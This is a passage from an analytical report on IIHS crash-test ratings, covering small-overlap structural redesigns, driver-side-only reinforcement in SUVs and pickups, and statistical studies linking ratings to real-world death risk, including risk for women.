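Volvo's long experience with a similar test probably explains most of the S60's structural result. IIHS attributed the intact cabin to reinforced upper rails and a steel cross member below the dashboard. The upper rails fit the layout that Volvo's engineers describe in the 2013 paper *Severe Frontal Collisions with Partial Overlap*, in which several beams on each side share the load. The lower beams follow the curve of the wheel housing, and the upper beams absorb energy and pass the force through the windscreen pillars into the roof and the body. Volvo introduced the layout with the 850 in 1991, two decades before IIHS's test, so it can't have been a response to the ratings.

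Volvo's own test was also very close to the one IIHS adopted. The S60's grade therefore shows that a manufacturer can protect drivers in this kind of crash if it sets out to, but not how well Volvo's cars cope with crashes their designers never considered. Volvo's history also doesn't explain the result of the Acura TL, which earned the same overall grade and whose front and side airbags worked together better than the S60's.

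The S60's restraints did less well. The dummy's head slid off the left side of the narrow front airbag into a gap, and the side airbag for the chest fired too late. Under the 2012 rules, those two faults would give the restraints an "acceptable" rating and add 2 demerit points, which still allows a "good" rating overall. Jakobsson and colleagues describe a real crash with the same mix of strong structure and weaker head protection. A Volvo XC70 travelling at about 80 km/h (50 mph) collided corner to corner with another car. Its footwell was almost undamaged, but the 79-year-old driver was unconscious for 15 minutes, probably because his head had hit the pillar and the door. The side curtain had not deployed, in line with the car's specification.

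Volvo's records of 4,770 frontal crashes with belted drivers show a similar pattern for leg injuries. A fifth of the crashes involved no more than the left third of the front, but they accounted for 35% of the moderate or worse leg injuries. The sample includes models designed before 1991, so it provides little evidence of how much the new layout helped.

Other manufacturers could have followed Volvo's example. In addition to the 1993 paper, *Frontal Crash Tests* (Planath-Skogsmo and Nilsson, 1994) compared the company's corner test with offset tests against a deformable barrier, a year before IIHS began rating cars. Adrian Lund, the president of IIHS, said in Volvo Cars' *New crash test aims to drive improvements in frontal collisions* (2012) that most carmakers designed their vehicles "to ace our moderate overlap frontal test" and the government's full-width test. That explanation fits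 the results, but we cannot tell from the grades alone how much stronger the corners would have been without the older tests.

### One car and one dummy

A model's rating usually comes from a single crash. IIHS applies the result from one 2012 Volvo S60 to every S60 sold in the United States from model year 2011 to 2018. It based the next generation's driver-side rating on a test that Volvo ran itself.

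Even laboratory crashes vary slightly. IIHS's *Small Overlap Frontal Crashworthiness Evaluation Crash Test Protocol (Version V)* (2016) allows the speed to vary by 0.6 mph and the overlap by one percentage point in either direction. For a 1,600 kg car, the energy can therefore range from 248 to 264 kJ. On a car 1.8 metres wide, the edge of the barrier can fall anywhere within a 36 mm band. Such differences could hardly account for the gap between the Lexus IS and the Volvo S60, but they might well reverse the order of the Fiesta, with 19 points, and the Mirage, with 20. Repeated crashes would be needed to find out.

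The only dummy in the car was the size of an average man, so the effect on a small woman sitting close to the steering wheel had to be inferred from the intrusion measurements. The barrier also always struck the driver's side. IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) reports that when IIHS crashed the passenger side of seven small SUVs with good driver-side ratings, only one performed at the same level.

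## Redesigned cars: what manufacturers changed and what they left alone

Within about two years of the first small-overlap ratings, 13 manufacturers had redesigned cars to do better in the test. By June 2016, IIHS had counted 97 vehicles with structural changes, and nearly three-quarters of them earned a good rating after the changes. But a good rating shows only that a car protects people well in the crash IIHS stages. To find out how far that protection extended, researchers examined which parts had changed and crashed some of the cars in ways that no rating covered.

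### Three ways to protect a corner

*Structural design strategies for improved small overlap crashworthiness performance* (Mueller, Brethwaite et al., 2014) compared crash tests of eight models before and after a redesign. Intrusion fell by 6 to 45 cm, and fell furthest in the models with the most changes.

Every redesign strengthened the passenger compartment. The hinge pillar and the sill have to hold when the barrier drives the front wheel back into them, so manufacturers used stronger steel for these parts or made them a few millimetres thicker. Two redesigns also changed the upper rail above the wheel so that it would carry more of the load.

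About a third added a structure that catches the barrier and pushes the car sideways off it. Singh's *Structural Design Considerations for a Lightweighted Vehicle to Achieve "Good" Rating* identifies three such deflectors on the 2014 Chevrolet Equinox, located at the bumper, on the frame rail and on the cradle that carries the engine. They fill part of the gap outside the rail, which gives the barrier something to push against. The car then slides away with more of its speed, so its structure has less energy to absorb.

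Deflectors probably depend more on the details of the test than strong cabins do, because a deflector has to meet the obstacle in the right place and at a suitable angle, while a reinforced pillar resists whatever pushes on it. Many manufacturers combined the methods. Mueller and colleagues examined 36 models tested after design changes, and half of those with the least intrusion had elements of all three strategies.

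The changes were cheap. Singh, of the engineering company EDAG, led simulations of a lightweight midsize sedan for NHTSA. The best combination of changes added 6.9 kg and $26.88 per car, at a production of 200,000 cars a year. *Structural Countermeasure/Research Program* (Singh, Ganesan and colleagues, 2018) put the additions for a 2014 Chevrolet Silverado pickup at 9.0 kg and $17.35. The dollar figures cover making the parts and fitting them to the body, but not the engineering work or any new airbags.

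### Stronger cabins and poorly matched restraints

A stiffer cabin can make the car stop more abruptly. If a car stopped from 40 mph over 1 metre, its average deceleration would be about 16 times gravity (speed squared, divided by twice the distance). Over 0.8 metres, it would be about 20 times gravity, and the belts and airbags would have to handle the extra deceleration. Deflectors reduce the change in speed but throw the driver further towards the door, where the head may miss the front airbag.

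Mueller and colleagues measured both effects. In three cases, the manufacturer had not adjusted the restraints well enough, and the risk of injury was higher than in the original car's test. Such a redesign could still improve a car's overall score. Under the 2012 rules, improving the structure from poor to good removed 10 penalty points, while letting the chest result slip from good to acceptable added only 2. Most drivers were probably safer too, since intrusion caused so many of the injuries in the case reviews, but better-matched restraints would have protected them more.

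The structural improvements also seem to have helped in a different corner crash, which NHTSA used in its research and for which the cars had earned no rating. In NHTSA's test, a barrier weighing about 2,490 kg, with a deformable face, hits a stationary car at 56 mph, at an angle of 15 degrees and with an overlap of 35%. Prasad and colleagues report that five cars with IIHS's highest award, which required at least an acceptable small-overlap rating, generally had less intrusion than 14 cars without it.

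But the dummies recorded similar injury risks in both groups. Part of that result is doubtful, because Prasad and colleagues also found that estimates based on the dummies' head rotation greatly overstated the risk of brain injury in real crashes. The study also compared different models, not the same cars before and after a redesign. It is better evidence that the stronger structures worked in a second kind of crash than that they would have left occupants no safer.

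### Seven cars crashed on the passenger's side

IIHS engineers noticed that some cars had reinforcements on the driver's side that were missing on the passenger's side. Mays's *Driver, Passenger May Not Get Same Crash Protection* quotes an IIHS spokesman saying they saw this "frequently enough" to run some tests. In a first trial, IIHS tested the passenger's side of two cars. The one with similar structures on both sides passed, and the one with visible upgrades only on the driver's side did worse.

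IIHS then ran the same 40 mph test on the passenger-side corner of seven small SUVs with good driver-side ratings. Only the Hyundai Tucson performed well enough for a good rating on both sides.

| Model | Driver's side | Passenger's side | Appearance of the two sides | Intrusion on the passenger's side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 Hyundai Tucson | Good | Good | Alike | Slightly more |
| 2015 Buick Encore | Good | Acceptable | Alike | Almost the same |
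| 2015 Honda CR-V | Good | Acceptable | Alike | Slightly more |
| 2015 Mazda CX-5 | Good | Acceptable | Alike | Substantially more |
| 2014 Subaru Forester | Good | Marginal | Alike | Substantially more |
| 2014 Nissan Rogue | Good | Marginal | Different | 10 inches more |
| 2015 Toyota RAV4 | Good | Poor | Different | 13 inches more |

In the RAV4, the maximum intrusion on the passenger's side was 13 inches (33 cm) greater than on the driver's side, and the passenger's door opened. The Rogue's hinge pillar tore off completely. According to The New York Times' *Risks Higher for Front-Seat Passengers in Some S.U.V. Crashes, Tests Show* (2016), the 2013 RAV4 earned a poor rating on the driver's side. Toyota raised that rating to good by 2015 but did not make the same improvements on the passenger's side.

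The Forester and the CX-5 are more worrying in one respect, because their two sides looked alike even after engineers removed the bumper covers. IIHS thinks the manufacturers probably used thicker or different material on the driver's side only. An inspection could not have revealed this, so finding the weakness required a crash test.

Some differences in the grades had causes other than one-sided reinforcement. The Encore's structure held up equally well on both sides, but the dummy's head slid between the driver's and passenger's airbags. The small differences in the Tucson and the CR-V could be ordinary variation between tests. Cars are also naturally a little uneven, because the supports for the steering wheel and pedals can brace the driver's footwell. Mazda made this point in a statement that appears in Purdue University's *Front-seat passengers in small SUVs face more injury risk than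 drivers*, although IIHS suspected one-sided strengthening in Mazda's CX-5. Across the seven cars, *Comparison of vehicle structure and occupant responses* (Mueller and Nolan, 2016) identifies greater intrusion as the main reason for the lower passenger-side grades.

The experiment therefore found a clear structural gap in four of seven cars. That share can't be generalized to all cars, because IIHS tested only small SUVs and ran the tests because it already suspected a problem. When IIHS began rating the passenger's side in 2017, it found no "glaring structural deficiencies" on that side of the midsize cars it tested, according to The Truth About Cars' *IIHS Throws Another Hurdle at Automakers* (2017). Head protection was the more urgent problem in those cars.

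### The comparison with right-hand-drive markets

IIHS also ran the older moderate-overlap test on the passenger's side of the CR-V and the RAV4. Both did well enough for a good rating, and their results differed little from those on the driver's side. The passenger's side of the same RAV4 model was poor in the small-overlap test. Toyota had given that side some frontal protection but left it weak in a type of crash that nobody rated.

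Becky Mueller, the IIHS engineer who led the study, attributes the good results to tests in other countries. Many models are sold worldwide, and in Australia, Japan and Britain the driver sits on the right, so a driver-side test there strikes the side where an American passenger sits. According to the Federal Register (2004), Australia's rating programme had used the offset test since 1994 and Japan's since 2000. Only IIHS ran a small-overlap test, so manufacturers had no similar reason to strengthen both corners.

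This explanation is plausible, but two cars are too few to settle it. Manufacturers also had about two decades to design for the moderate-overlap test, compared with four years for the small-overlap test. And the US government's full-width test loads both frame rails, which gives manufacturers another reason to make them equally strong. To separate these causes, researchers would need to compare models sold worldwide with models sold only in left-hand-drive countries.

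If Mueller is right, the programmes together protected more people than any one of them had set out to protect, because they hit different sides of the car and manufacturers sold much the same design everywhere. But Euro NCAP, IIHS and the Australian and Japanese programmes all used the same overlap, type of barrier and speed, so none of them tested the outer corners on either side. A fifth programme would have added little with the same barrier, but could have exposed the weakness years earlier with a narrower one.

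A single programme can get some of the same benefit by varying its own test. In its roof-strength test, IIHS chose at random which side to press, so manufacturers had to strengthen both sides. Mays reports that IIHS considered doing the same in the small-overlap test.

### Why the driver's side came first

Manufacturers had a reasonable case for starting with the driver's side, and IIHS had encouraged them to do so. Every car on the road has a driver, but many have no front passenger. Suppose engineers have time to fix either both sides of 10 models or only the driver's side of 20, all the models sell equally well, and a front passenger is present on a quarter of trips. Fixing both sides would protect the equivalent of 12.5 occupied seats, while fixing only the driver's side would protect 20. Manufacturers had told IIHS that they faced this kind of choice, according to The New York Times.

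The cost of parts was probably not the main obstacle. Singh and colleagues estimated that reinforcing both sides of a 2014 Honda Accord for NHTSA's oblique test would add 4.3 kg and $24.37. Altering a car already in production is harder than including the reinforcement in a new design, and several of the improved SUVs were old designs with added parts. The Tucson, by contrast, was a full redesign of a model that had earned a poor rating (Meier, *IIHS Finds Front Passenger Gets Less Crash Protection, May Add New Test*). Toyota said it had strengthened both sides of cars on its new platform, starting with the 2016 Prius.

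The arithmetic justifies one-sided repairs only as a first step. By 2016, the test was four years old, and Mueller reminded manufacturers that "the short term doesn't last forever". Buyers also couldn't tell a car with two strong corners from a car with one, because both earned the same good rating. More than 1,600 right-front passengers died in frontal crashes in 2014, although nobody knows how many of those crashes resembled the test.

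The difference between two versions of Ford's 2015 F-150 pickup is harder to explain by the greater number of drivers. IIHS usually tests only a vehicle's best-selling version, here the crew cab, which has four full doors and earned a good small-overlap rating. IIHS also tested the extended cab, which has smaller rear doors, after people questioned whether it would do as well. It earned only a marginal rating. Its footwell and brake pedals moved back 10 to 13 inches, and the dashboard jammed against the dummy's lower legs.

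Both versions carry a driver, but only the crew cab had the extra frame parts. IIHS (2015) quotes its research chief, David Zuby, as saying that Ford added them "to earn a good small overlap rating" and an award. Both versions had five stars from NHTSA for frontal protection and good ratings in the other four IIHS crashworthiness evaluations, so no other published rating revealed the extended cab's weakness. Extended cabs made up 43% of the market for 2013 pickups, and crew cabs 50%.

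Ford may simply have started with the version that sold best, and it had done more than the law required. In Claims Journal's *New Aluminum Ford F-150 Crash Test Reveals Serious Injury Risk* (2015), Ford says it was the first to equip full-size pickups for this crash. For 2016, it added parts to control the front wheel's movement and reinforced the hinge pillar and sill, and the extended cab earned a good rating. Ford planned the same changes for the regular cab, which IIHS had not tested, according to Consumer Reports' *Ford F-150 Tops Latest Pickup Truck Crash Tests*. IIHS responded by testing two cab styles of each large pickup.

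Ford and Toyota at first added protection only where the rating applied, and extended it later at a modest cost in parts. This is strong evidence that they designed to the test, though the crash results can't show what either company intended. It also fits economic models in which people put their effort into the tasks that are rewarded. The improvements were still real, since drivers of the RAV4 and the F-150 crew cab got stronger cars.

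### Whether offset tests made cars too stiff

Critics had earlier argued that the 40% offset test encouraged manufacturers to build stiffer fronts, which might protect a car's own occupants but make the car more dangerous to people in a vehicle it hit.

If the fronts of two colliding cars behave like springs, each pushes on the other with the same force F and absorbs energy equal to F²/2K, where K is its stiffness. If one front is twice as stiff as the other, it absorbs a third of the energy and the softer one absorbs two-thirds.

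Nolan and Lund answered the criticism for IIHS in *Frontal Offset Deformable Barrier Crash Testing and Its Effect on Vehicle Stiffness*. They accepted that simple models support it but argued that a manufacturer can keep the outer part of the front soft and stiffen only the area near the passenger compartment. If the compartment collapses before the front has finished crumpling, the front may even need to be softer.

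They estimated the stiffness of 80 vehicles from the government's full-width test, using the equation ½MV² = ½Kx², where M is the car's mass, V its speed, K its stiffness and x the distance it crushed. For example, a 1,600 kg car that crushes by 0.7 metres at 35 mph has a stiffness of about 800 kilonewtons per metre. Stiffness ranged from about 400 to 1,700 kilonewtons per metre across the vehicles. It was not significantly related to the structural grade in the offset test, even after allowing for mass and the length of the front.

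Nolan and Lund then examined eight models whose grades had changed sharply after a redesign, seven of them for the better. The improved vehicles showed no sign of being stiffer than their predecessors in the first half-metre of crushing. Toyota's Sienna van was about a third less stiff than the Previa it replaced, but its cabin held up much better. The one model that got worse, the Nissan Quest, had almost the same stiffness as before. Its redesign had added a sliding door, and the structure around the opening buckled.

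These results show that a car can do well without a stiffer front, but they don't show that manufacturers generally avoided stiffening it. Nolan and Lund list stiffness before and after redesign for nine models with improved structural grades. Six became stiffer, five of them by about 20% or more. The Subaru Legacy's stiffness, for example, rose from 608 to 1,077. Four of those five models were not among the eight that Nolan and Lund examined closely. Extra stiffness near the cabin might explain the increases, but Nolan and Lund also acknowledge that the full-width test may not capture what happens in an offset crash.

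NHTSA tested the danger to other people more directly by crashing older and redesigned versions of six models each into a 1997 Honda Accord, with both vehicles travelling at 35 mph. All six models had improved in the IIHS offset test. The redesigned version produced a higher head injury measure for the Accord's driver dummy in five of the six pairs and higher chest acceleration in four. If the redesigns had made no difference, there would still have been about an 11% chance of higher head readings in at least five pairs. The redesigns may also have changed more than stiffness, so the results suggest a danger but don't prove it.

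In 2005, NHTSA stopped considering a legal requirement for an offset test, saying that it needed more research. Manufacturers shared its concern, but IIHS called the fears "unsubstantiated". NHTSA had estimated in the Federal Register that such a requirement could prevent 1,300 to 8,000 moderate or worse leg injuries a year.

Stiffness was also only part of the danger to people in smaller cars. The fronts of many SUVs and pickups were too high to meet a car's energy-absorbing structure, and from 2009 manufacturers aligned the two better under a voluntary agreement. Manufacturers also strengthened cars and added side airbags. IIHS's *Supersizing vehicles offers minimal safety benefits* credits these changes with making SUVs and pickups substantially less dangerous to people in cars. The offset ratings stayed in place throughout, so any stiffness they encouraged did not prevent that improvement.

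## Death statistics: whether better ratings saved lives

Crash tests of redesigned cars measure how well their structures hold up, but not how many lives the redesigns save. To estimate that, researchers compare death records for cars with different ratings. In IIHS's own studies, drivers of good-rated cars were less likely to die than drivers of poor-rated ones, by 46% in frontal crashes for the moderate-overlap rating, 70% in left-side crashes for the side rating, and 12% in frontal crashes for the small-overlap rating. These percentages come from different kinds of comparison, so they can't be used to rank the tests by value.

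### Counting deaths against crashes

The standard method is to divide the number of drivers who died by the number involved in police-reported crashes, then compare this death rate across ratings. Teoh and Lund used it in *IIHS Side Crash Test Ratings and Occupant Death Risk in Real-World Crashes* to study the IIHS side test, in which a barrier shaped like the front of an SUV hits the driver's side at 31 mph. They took deaths from 2000 to 2009 from NHTSA's census of fatal crashes and estimated the number of crashes from a national sample of police reports. They included only models with standard side airbags, so that differences between ratings wouldn't just reflect whether a car had them.

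| Side rating for driver protection | Drivers who died | Drivers in left-side crashes | Deaths per 100,000 drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 150 | 163,657 | 92 |
| Acceptable | 44 | 32,390 | 136 |
| Marginal | 99 | 52,072 | 190 |
| Poor | 64 | 18,433 | 347 |

The death rate in good-rated cars was 73% lower than in poor-rated ones. Some of that gap could reflect who drives which car. Drivers aged 65 or over were about twice as likely to die in a left-side crash as drivers aged 30 to 64. Teoh and Lund therefore used logistic regression, which estimates how each factor affects the odds of death while holding the others constant. After they adjusted for the driver's age and sex and the vehicle's type and weight, the gap between good and poor cars was still 70%, and the gap with poor cars was 64% for acceptable cars and 49% for marginal ones.

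Researchers can also divide deaths by the number of registered vehicles, but then a car that helps drivers avoid crashes looks as if it protects people well in a crash. Electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to prevent skids, would have this effect. Dividing by the number of crashes removes this problem but can't fully correct for how violent the crashes were. If reckless drivers tend to own poor-rated cars, those cars will have more deaths for reasons unrelated to their structure.

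The structure grade predicted deaths better than any other part of the side rating. Once Teoh and Lund had accounted for that grade, the dummy's readings did not improve the prediction by a statistically significant amount. This supports IIHS's decision to count intrusion separately in the small-overlap test, where dummies had recorded good results in cars whose structure collapsed.

The side rating itself may not explain the whole 70%. In the same study, cars with a good overall side rating had 68% fewer deaths per registered vehicle than poor-rated cars in crashes on the occupant's side, but they also had 57% fewer in frontal crashes and 65% fewer in rear crashes. Teoh and Lund think stronger cabins help in many kinds of crash, which is plausible, but good-rated cars may also have been newer, with better frontal protection and stability control.

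Frontal deaths in good-rated cars were 43% of the rate in poor-rated cars, and side deaths were 32%. If the difference in frontal deaths reflected everything about these cars except their side protection, side protection would account for a reduction of only about 26% in side deaths, because 32 divided by 43 is 74%. This is a conservative estimate because it excludes the benefit of any strength that also helped in frontal crashes. The rating's own effect is probably between 26% and 70%.

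### Comparing two drivers in the same collision

The 46% figure for the moderate-overlap rating comes from a different study design. According to Insurance Journal's *Institute’s Revamp of Crash Tests Puts Manufacturers in Driver’s Seat* (2006), IIHS researchers used 14 years of federal death records to compare drivers of good-rated vehicles with drivers of the poor-rated vehicles they crashed into, adjusting for vehicle weight, age, sex and other factors. Drivers of acceptable or marginal vehicles were about 33% less likely to die than drivers of poor-rated ones.

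Both drivers were in the same collision, so this design accounts for differences in crash severity better than the standard one. But it measures only the gap between the two drivers. If the good-rated car also did more damage to the car it hit, the gap would widen without its own driver being any safer. NHTSA's tests, which crashed redesigned vehicles into a Honda Accord, had suggested this could happen, so 46% may overstate the protection somewhat.

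The estimate also depends heavily on which crashes researchers include. Farmer (2005), in *Relationships of frontal offset crash test results to real-world driver fatality rates*, found that the odds of death in head-on crashes were 74% lower for the driver of the vehicle rated good. There were few cases, and the plausible range was 28% to 91%. Across all two-vehicle crashes between similar vehicles, the difference was only 34% and was not statistically significant. This pattern is expected if the ratings predict best in crashes that resemble the test.

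### Why the small-overlap effect looks small

*IIHS small overlap frontal crash test ratings and real-world driver death risk* (Teoh and Monfort, 2023) returned to the standard method for the small-overlap test. Drivers of good-rated vehicles were 12% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of poor-rated ones. The reduction was 11% for acceptable vehicles and 5% for marginal ones, though the 5% reduction was not statistically significant.

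The 12% figure covers all frontal crashes, because federal databases lack the detail needed to identify small-overlap crashes. IIHS therefore expects the effect to be much larger in the crashes that the test represents.

To see how much larger, imagine 100 drivers who died in frontal crashes in poor-rated cars, 25 of them in small-overlap crashes. In good-rated cars, 12 of the 100 would have lived. If all 12 were among the 25, the risk of death in small-overlap crashes is 12/25, or 48%, lower in good-rated cars.

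That calculation assumes that small overlaps cause a quarter of frontal deaths and that the rating makes no difference in other frontal crashes. The quarter comes from the IIHS case reviews, which included serious injuries as well as deaths. In NHTSA's review of deaths, corner impacts made up 13%, so deaths in those impacts would have to fall by about 92%. In the carmakers' study, at most about 8% of crashes resembled the test. At that share, saving every one of those drivers would reduce frontal deaths by only about 8%, so some of the 12% would have to come from other crashes.

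The second assumption is doubtful too, since a stronger cabin should help in some other frontal crashes. If a good rating reduced deaths in those crashes by just 5%, that would account for nearly 4 of the 12 lives. Deaths in small-overlap crashes would then have fallen by 33% instead of 48%. The 48% therefore illustrates how a large effect can look small in national data, but nobody has measured it directly.

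### What the top grade adds

Drivers of acceptable cars did almost as well as drivers of good ones, with reductions in death risk of 11% versus 12% for the small-overlap rating and 64% versus 70% for the side rating. Most of the measurable benefit came from getting out of the bottom grades. Improving a car from acceptable to good may have saved few lives, although the estimates are too rough to rule out a worthwhile gain.

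Researchers can learn more from the underlying measurements than from the grades. In *The association between data collected in IIHS side crash tests*, Teoh and Arbelaez (2022) found that 10 cm less intrusion at the pillar between the front and rear doors was associated with a 30% lower risk of death for drivers in left-side crashes. Every other measurement they examined was also associated with the risk of death, even though at least three-quarters of the vehicles were already in the good range on most measurements. Cars with the same top grade can thus differ in ways that affect survival, and buyers can't see those differences in the ratings when most cars earn the top grade.

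### The estimate of 48,352 lives saved

In June 2026, IIHS published an estimate for its whole crashworthiness programme. In *Lives saved through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety’s crashworthiness ratings program*, Schumacher, Teoh and Nolan (2026) calculated that improvements made in response to five tests saved 48,352 lives from 1999 to 2024.

They first worked out each test's effectiveness, E, which is the percentage by which the death rate in good-rated cars was lower than in all other rated cars. They then asked how many people would have died each year if the share of rated cars with a good rating had never risen:

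Lives saved = D × E × (G − G₀) / (1 − E × G)

D is the number of deaths that year, G is the share of rated cars with a good rating that year, and G₀ is the share at the start. For example, if 1,000 people died, E was 20%, and G had risen from 40% to 80%, the formula gives 1,000 × 0.2 × 0.4 / 0.84, or about 95 lives saved.

| Test | Lives saved, belted people | Lives saved, unbelted people | Total |
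|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate overlap | 7,831 | 17,089 | 24,920 |
| Small overlap, driver's side | 2,015 | 1,577 | 3,592 |
| Small overlap, passenger's side | 39 | 146 | 185 |
| Side | 11,311 | 6,913 | 18,224 |
| Roof strength | 265 | 1,167 | 1,432 |

The small-overlap tests account for few of the lives saved, partly because they are recent and cars stay on the road for a long time. By 2018, 64% of registered vehicles had a good moderate-overlap rating but only 14% had a good small-overlap rating, according to *IIHS crashworthiness evaluation programs and the U.S. vehicle fleet* (2019), by the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), an IIHS affiliate.

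The largest uncertainty comes from assuming that cars would not have improved without the tests. Manufacturers had other reasons to improve them, including federal rules on side protection and the offset tests in Europe, Australia and Japan. Better steel and design software might have made cars stronger anyway. If half the rise in good ratings would have happened without IIHS, its programme should be credited with only about half of the estimated lives saved.

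Schumacher and colleagues tried to separate some of these causes. They included only vehicles with frontal airbags and, from model year 2008 on, only those that also had side airbags and stability control. With different cut-off years, or no restriction at all, the total stayed between 50,349 and 55,149. Those totals were calculated before separating belted from unbelted people. They also argue that NCAP's frontal test was already more than a decade old when IIHS began its tests, so manufacturers had had time to respond to it. This is a reasonable answer to the suggestion that NCAP deserves the credit, but it does not address foreign tests or general technical progress.

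Some of the choices behind the estimate could make it too low. IIHS's side ratings encouraged manufacturers to fit side airbags, for instance, and the main estimate leaves out much of that benefit. Manufacturers may also have improved models that IIHS never rated.

The figures for unbelted people, who make up more than half of the 48,352, look less reliable than those for belted people. The moderate-overlap rating appears to reduce deaths by 44% among unbelted people but only 19% among belted ones, even though the test uses a belted dummy. One likely reason is that the researchers divided deaths by registered vehicles. Registration records don't show belt use, and the researchers had found that people in good-rated cars wore belts more often. If 8% of people in good-rated cars and 12% of people in other cars were unbelted, unbelted deaths per registered vehicle would be a third lower in the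 good-rated cars even if both protected people equally well.

The estimate also doesn't adjust for drivers' age or sex or for vehicle weight. For the driver's side small-overlap test, it uses an effectiveness of 20% for belted people and 25% for unbelted people. Teoh and Monfort, who did adjust for these factors, found only 12% when they compared good cars with poor ones. Schumacher and colleagues compared good cars with all the others, including acceptable cars that did nearly as well, so their effect should have been smaller. Using 12% instead would cut the estimate of 3,592 lives saved roughly in half.

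NHTSA has been more cautious. According to Schumacher and colleagues, NHTSA credited vehicle safety improvements since the late 1960s with saving 40,348 lives in 2019, about half of them through seat belts, in a 2024 report. It credited rating programmes separately only for the first few years of NCAP, because later improvements overlapped with technologies it had already counted. The two agencies' figures are compatible on how much safer cars became, but the agencies divide the credit differently.

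IIHS (2026) values the lives saved at $538 billion and compares this with $600 million in funding from insurers, a return of nearly 900 to 1. That ratio leaves out what manufacturers and buyers paid for the stronger cars. IIHS employees carried out this study and all the IIHS studies above, and the institute benefits from showing that its tests work. The death records are public and the methods are standard, but results from outside researchers are still a useful check.

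### What government and independent studies found

In 1994, NHTSA examined its own ratings at the direction of Congress. It studied 396 head-on collisions in which both drivers wore seat belts, and used age, sex and vehicle weight to calculate each driver's expected risk of death. For example, in a collision between a 3,000-pound car driven by a 20-year-old man and a 2,500-pound car driven by a 50-year-old woman, NHTSA (1994) expected the woman to be 10.8 times as likely to die as the man. After NHTSA adjusted for these factors, drivers of cars with good NCAP scores had a 15% to 25% lower risk of death than drivers of cars with poor scores.

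The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, was more sceptical. Its *Reliability and Validity of DOT Crash Tests* (1995) sorted cars into five equal groups by their NCAP scores and compared death rates for belted drivers in frontal crashes. The worst-scoring fifth had clearly higher death rates, but the other four groups did not differ significantly from one another. NCAP scores could identify the most dangerous cars, but they gave buyers little help in comparing the risk of death between two better ones.

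Unreliable scores may explain part of this. GAO compared NCAP results with tests that manufacturers had run in nearly the same way. Using the manufacturer's test instead would have changed a car's rating by one star in 32% of cases and by two or more in 8%. When chance gives some cars the wrong rating, the death rates of neighbouring ratings look more alike than they would if every car were rated correctly.

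GAO also found that the average chance of serious injury in NCAP's test had fallen from over 50% in 1980 to under 20% in 1993. GAO thought the tests had probably helped make real crashes more survivable but could not determine by how much.

To control for differences between people who buy different kinds of car, the economists Harless and Hoffer (2007), in *Do laboratory frontal crash test programs predict driver fatality risk?*, compared versions of the same model that had received different ratings. Someone who buys a family sedan probably drives more like the person who bought its previous version than like the owner of a sports car. Among passenger cars, drivers of versions with one to four government stars had a substantially higher risk of death than drivers of five-star versions. The IIHS offset rating also predicted deaths in cars, though the sample was smaller.

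Neither rating predicted deaths in trucks. According to VCU News (2007), trucks with the worst possible rating had lower driver death rates on average than trucks with the best. Better ratings probably didn't make trucks more dangerous. A truck's weight protects its driver in a collision with a car regardless of the truck's structure, which could hide the effect of the rating. The sample may also have been too small. Still, the result gave truck buyers little reason to rely on these ratings.

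The European evidence is similarly mixed. *Relationship between Vehicle Safety Ratings and Drivers' Injury Severity* (Fu and Lee, 2022) describes a study by Lie and Tingvall of two-car crashes involving cars that Euro NCAP had rated. Severe and fatal injuries were less common in the better-rated cars, but minor injuries were not. This is not surprising, since the test was designed around severe crashes, but minor injuries are much more common than severe ones. Fu and Lee also cite American research that linked better ratings to less severe injuries, though the effect was much smaller than the researchers had expected.

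The outside studies support the most important part of IIHS's case, that ratings identify dangerous passenger cars. They give less support to fine distinctions between grades, and none confirms the total of 48,352 lives.

### Women's risk and the evidence from newer cars

IIHS's side test has used dummies the size of a small woman since it began in 2003, while its frontal tests use an average-sized male dummy as the driver. According to IIHS's *Vehicles that earn good side-impact ratings have lower driver death risk* (2011), the institute chose the smaller dummies because women are more likely than men to have serious head injuries in side impacts.

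Fu and Lee studied 14,762 drivers in two-vehicle crashes in Maryland between 2015 and 2020 to see whether government star ratings were equally informative for men and women. For most men, more stars were associated with a lower risk of severe injury. For women, higher overall and frontal ratings reduced the risk by only about 5% on average, and the estimated effects were split almost evenly between benefit and harm. More than 90% of the vehicles had four or five stars, which left little variation to study. The results are stronger evidence that the ratings were not very informative for women than that higher ratings put any women in danger.

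Other researchers have compared women's and men's risk of death directly. Women and men tend to have different crashes, so these researchers use double-pair comparison, in which another person in the same car serves as a benchmark. *Female vs. male relative fatality risk in fatal motor vehicle crashes* (Abrams and Bass, 2024) gives an example with belted drivers of about 25 whose front passenger was a man aged 25 to 34. In cars driven by women, 59 drivers and 53 passengers died, a ratio of 1.11. In cars driven by men, 103 drivers and 110 passengers died, a ratio of 0.94. Dividing the first ratio by the second gives 1.19, so the women's risk of death was 19% higher than the men's, measured against the same kind of passenger.

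One such comparison proves little, so Abrams and Bass combined many. In passenger-car crashes from 1975 to 2020, 25-year-old women were 20% more likely to die than men of the same age in matched conditions. In crashes from 2010 to 2020, the difference was 11.7%, with a plausible range of 4% to 21%.

*Female Crash Fatality Risk Relative to Males for Similar Physical Impacts* (Noh, Atwood and colleagues, 2022), an NHTSA study, used the same kind of comparison but grouped vehicles by model year. It found that the gap in fatality risk between women and men had narrowed sharply in newer vehicles.

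| Model years | Women's extra risk of death, front seats | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–1999 | 19.9% | 18.6% to 21.2% |
| 2000–2020 | 9.4% | 7.2% to 11.6% |
| 2010–2020 | 6.3% | 0.9% to 11.7% |
| 2015–2020 | 2.9% | −6.9% to 12.7% |

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Abrams and Bass's figure for 2010 to 2020 covers crashes in those years, so it includes many older cars. It also applies to 25-year-olds, while NHTSA's figures cover ages 16 to 96, and Noh and colleagues found that the gap was largest among the young. The widely repeated figure of about 20% therefore describes new cars poorly. But the newest models have had too few fatal crashes to show that the gap has closed, and the data for 2015 to 2020 models are consistent with anything from a slightly lower risk for women to one 12.7% higher.

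It is unclear how much of the improvement came from ratings. NHTSA added a female dummy to its safety standards and, from model year 2011, to all NCAP tests, while manufacturers were fitting better belts and airbags. In vehicles with airbags and belts that tighten in a crash and then give slightly to limit the force on the chest, belted women's risk was 5.8% higher than belted men's. Those belts and airbags help both men and women, and manufacturers had several reasons to install them.

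## Studies of buyers and sales: what comparable ratings achieved

Ratings can make people safer in two ways, both of which depend on grades that people can compare. Buyers can switch to cars with better grades, or manufacturers can improve their cars to avoid a bad grade. Switching protects only the people who use the ratings, while a better design protects everyone who buys the car.

### What a common test makes comparable

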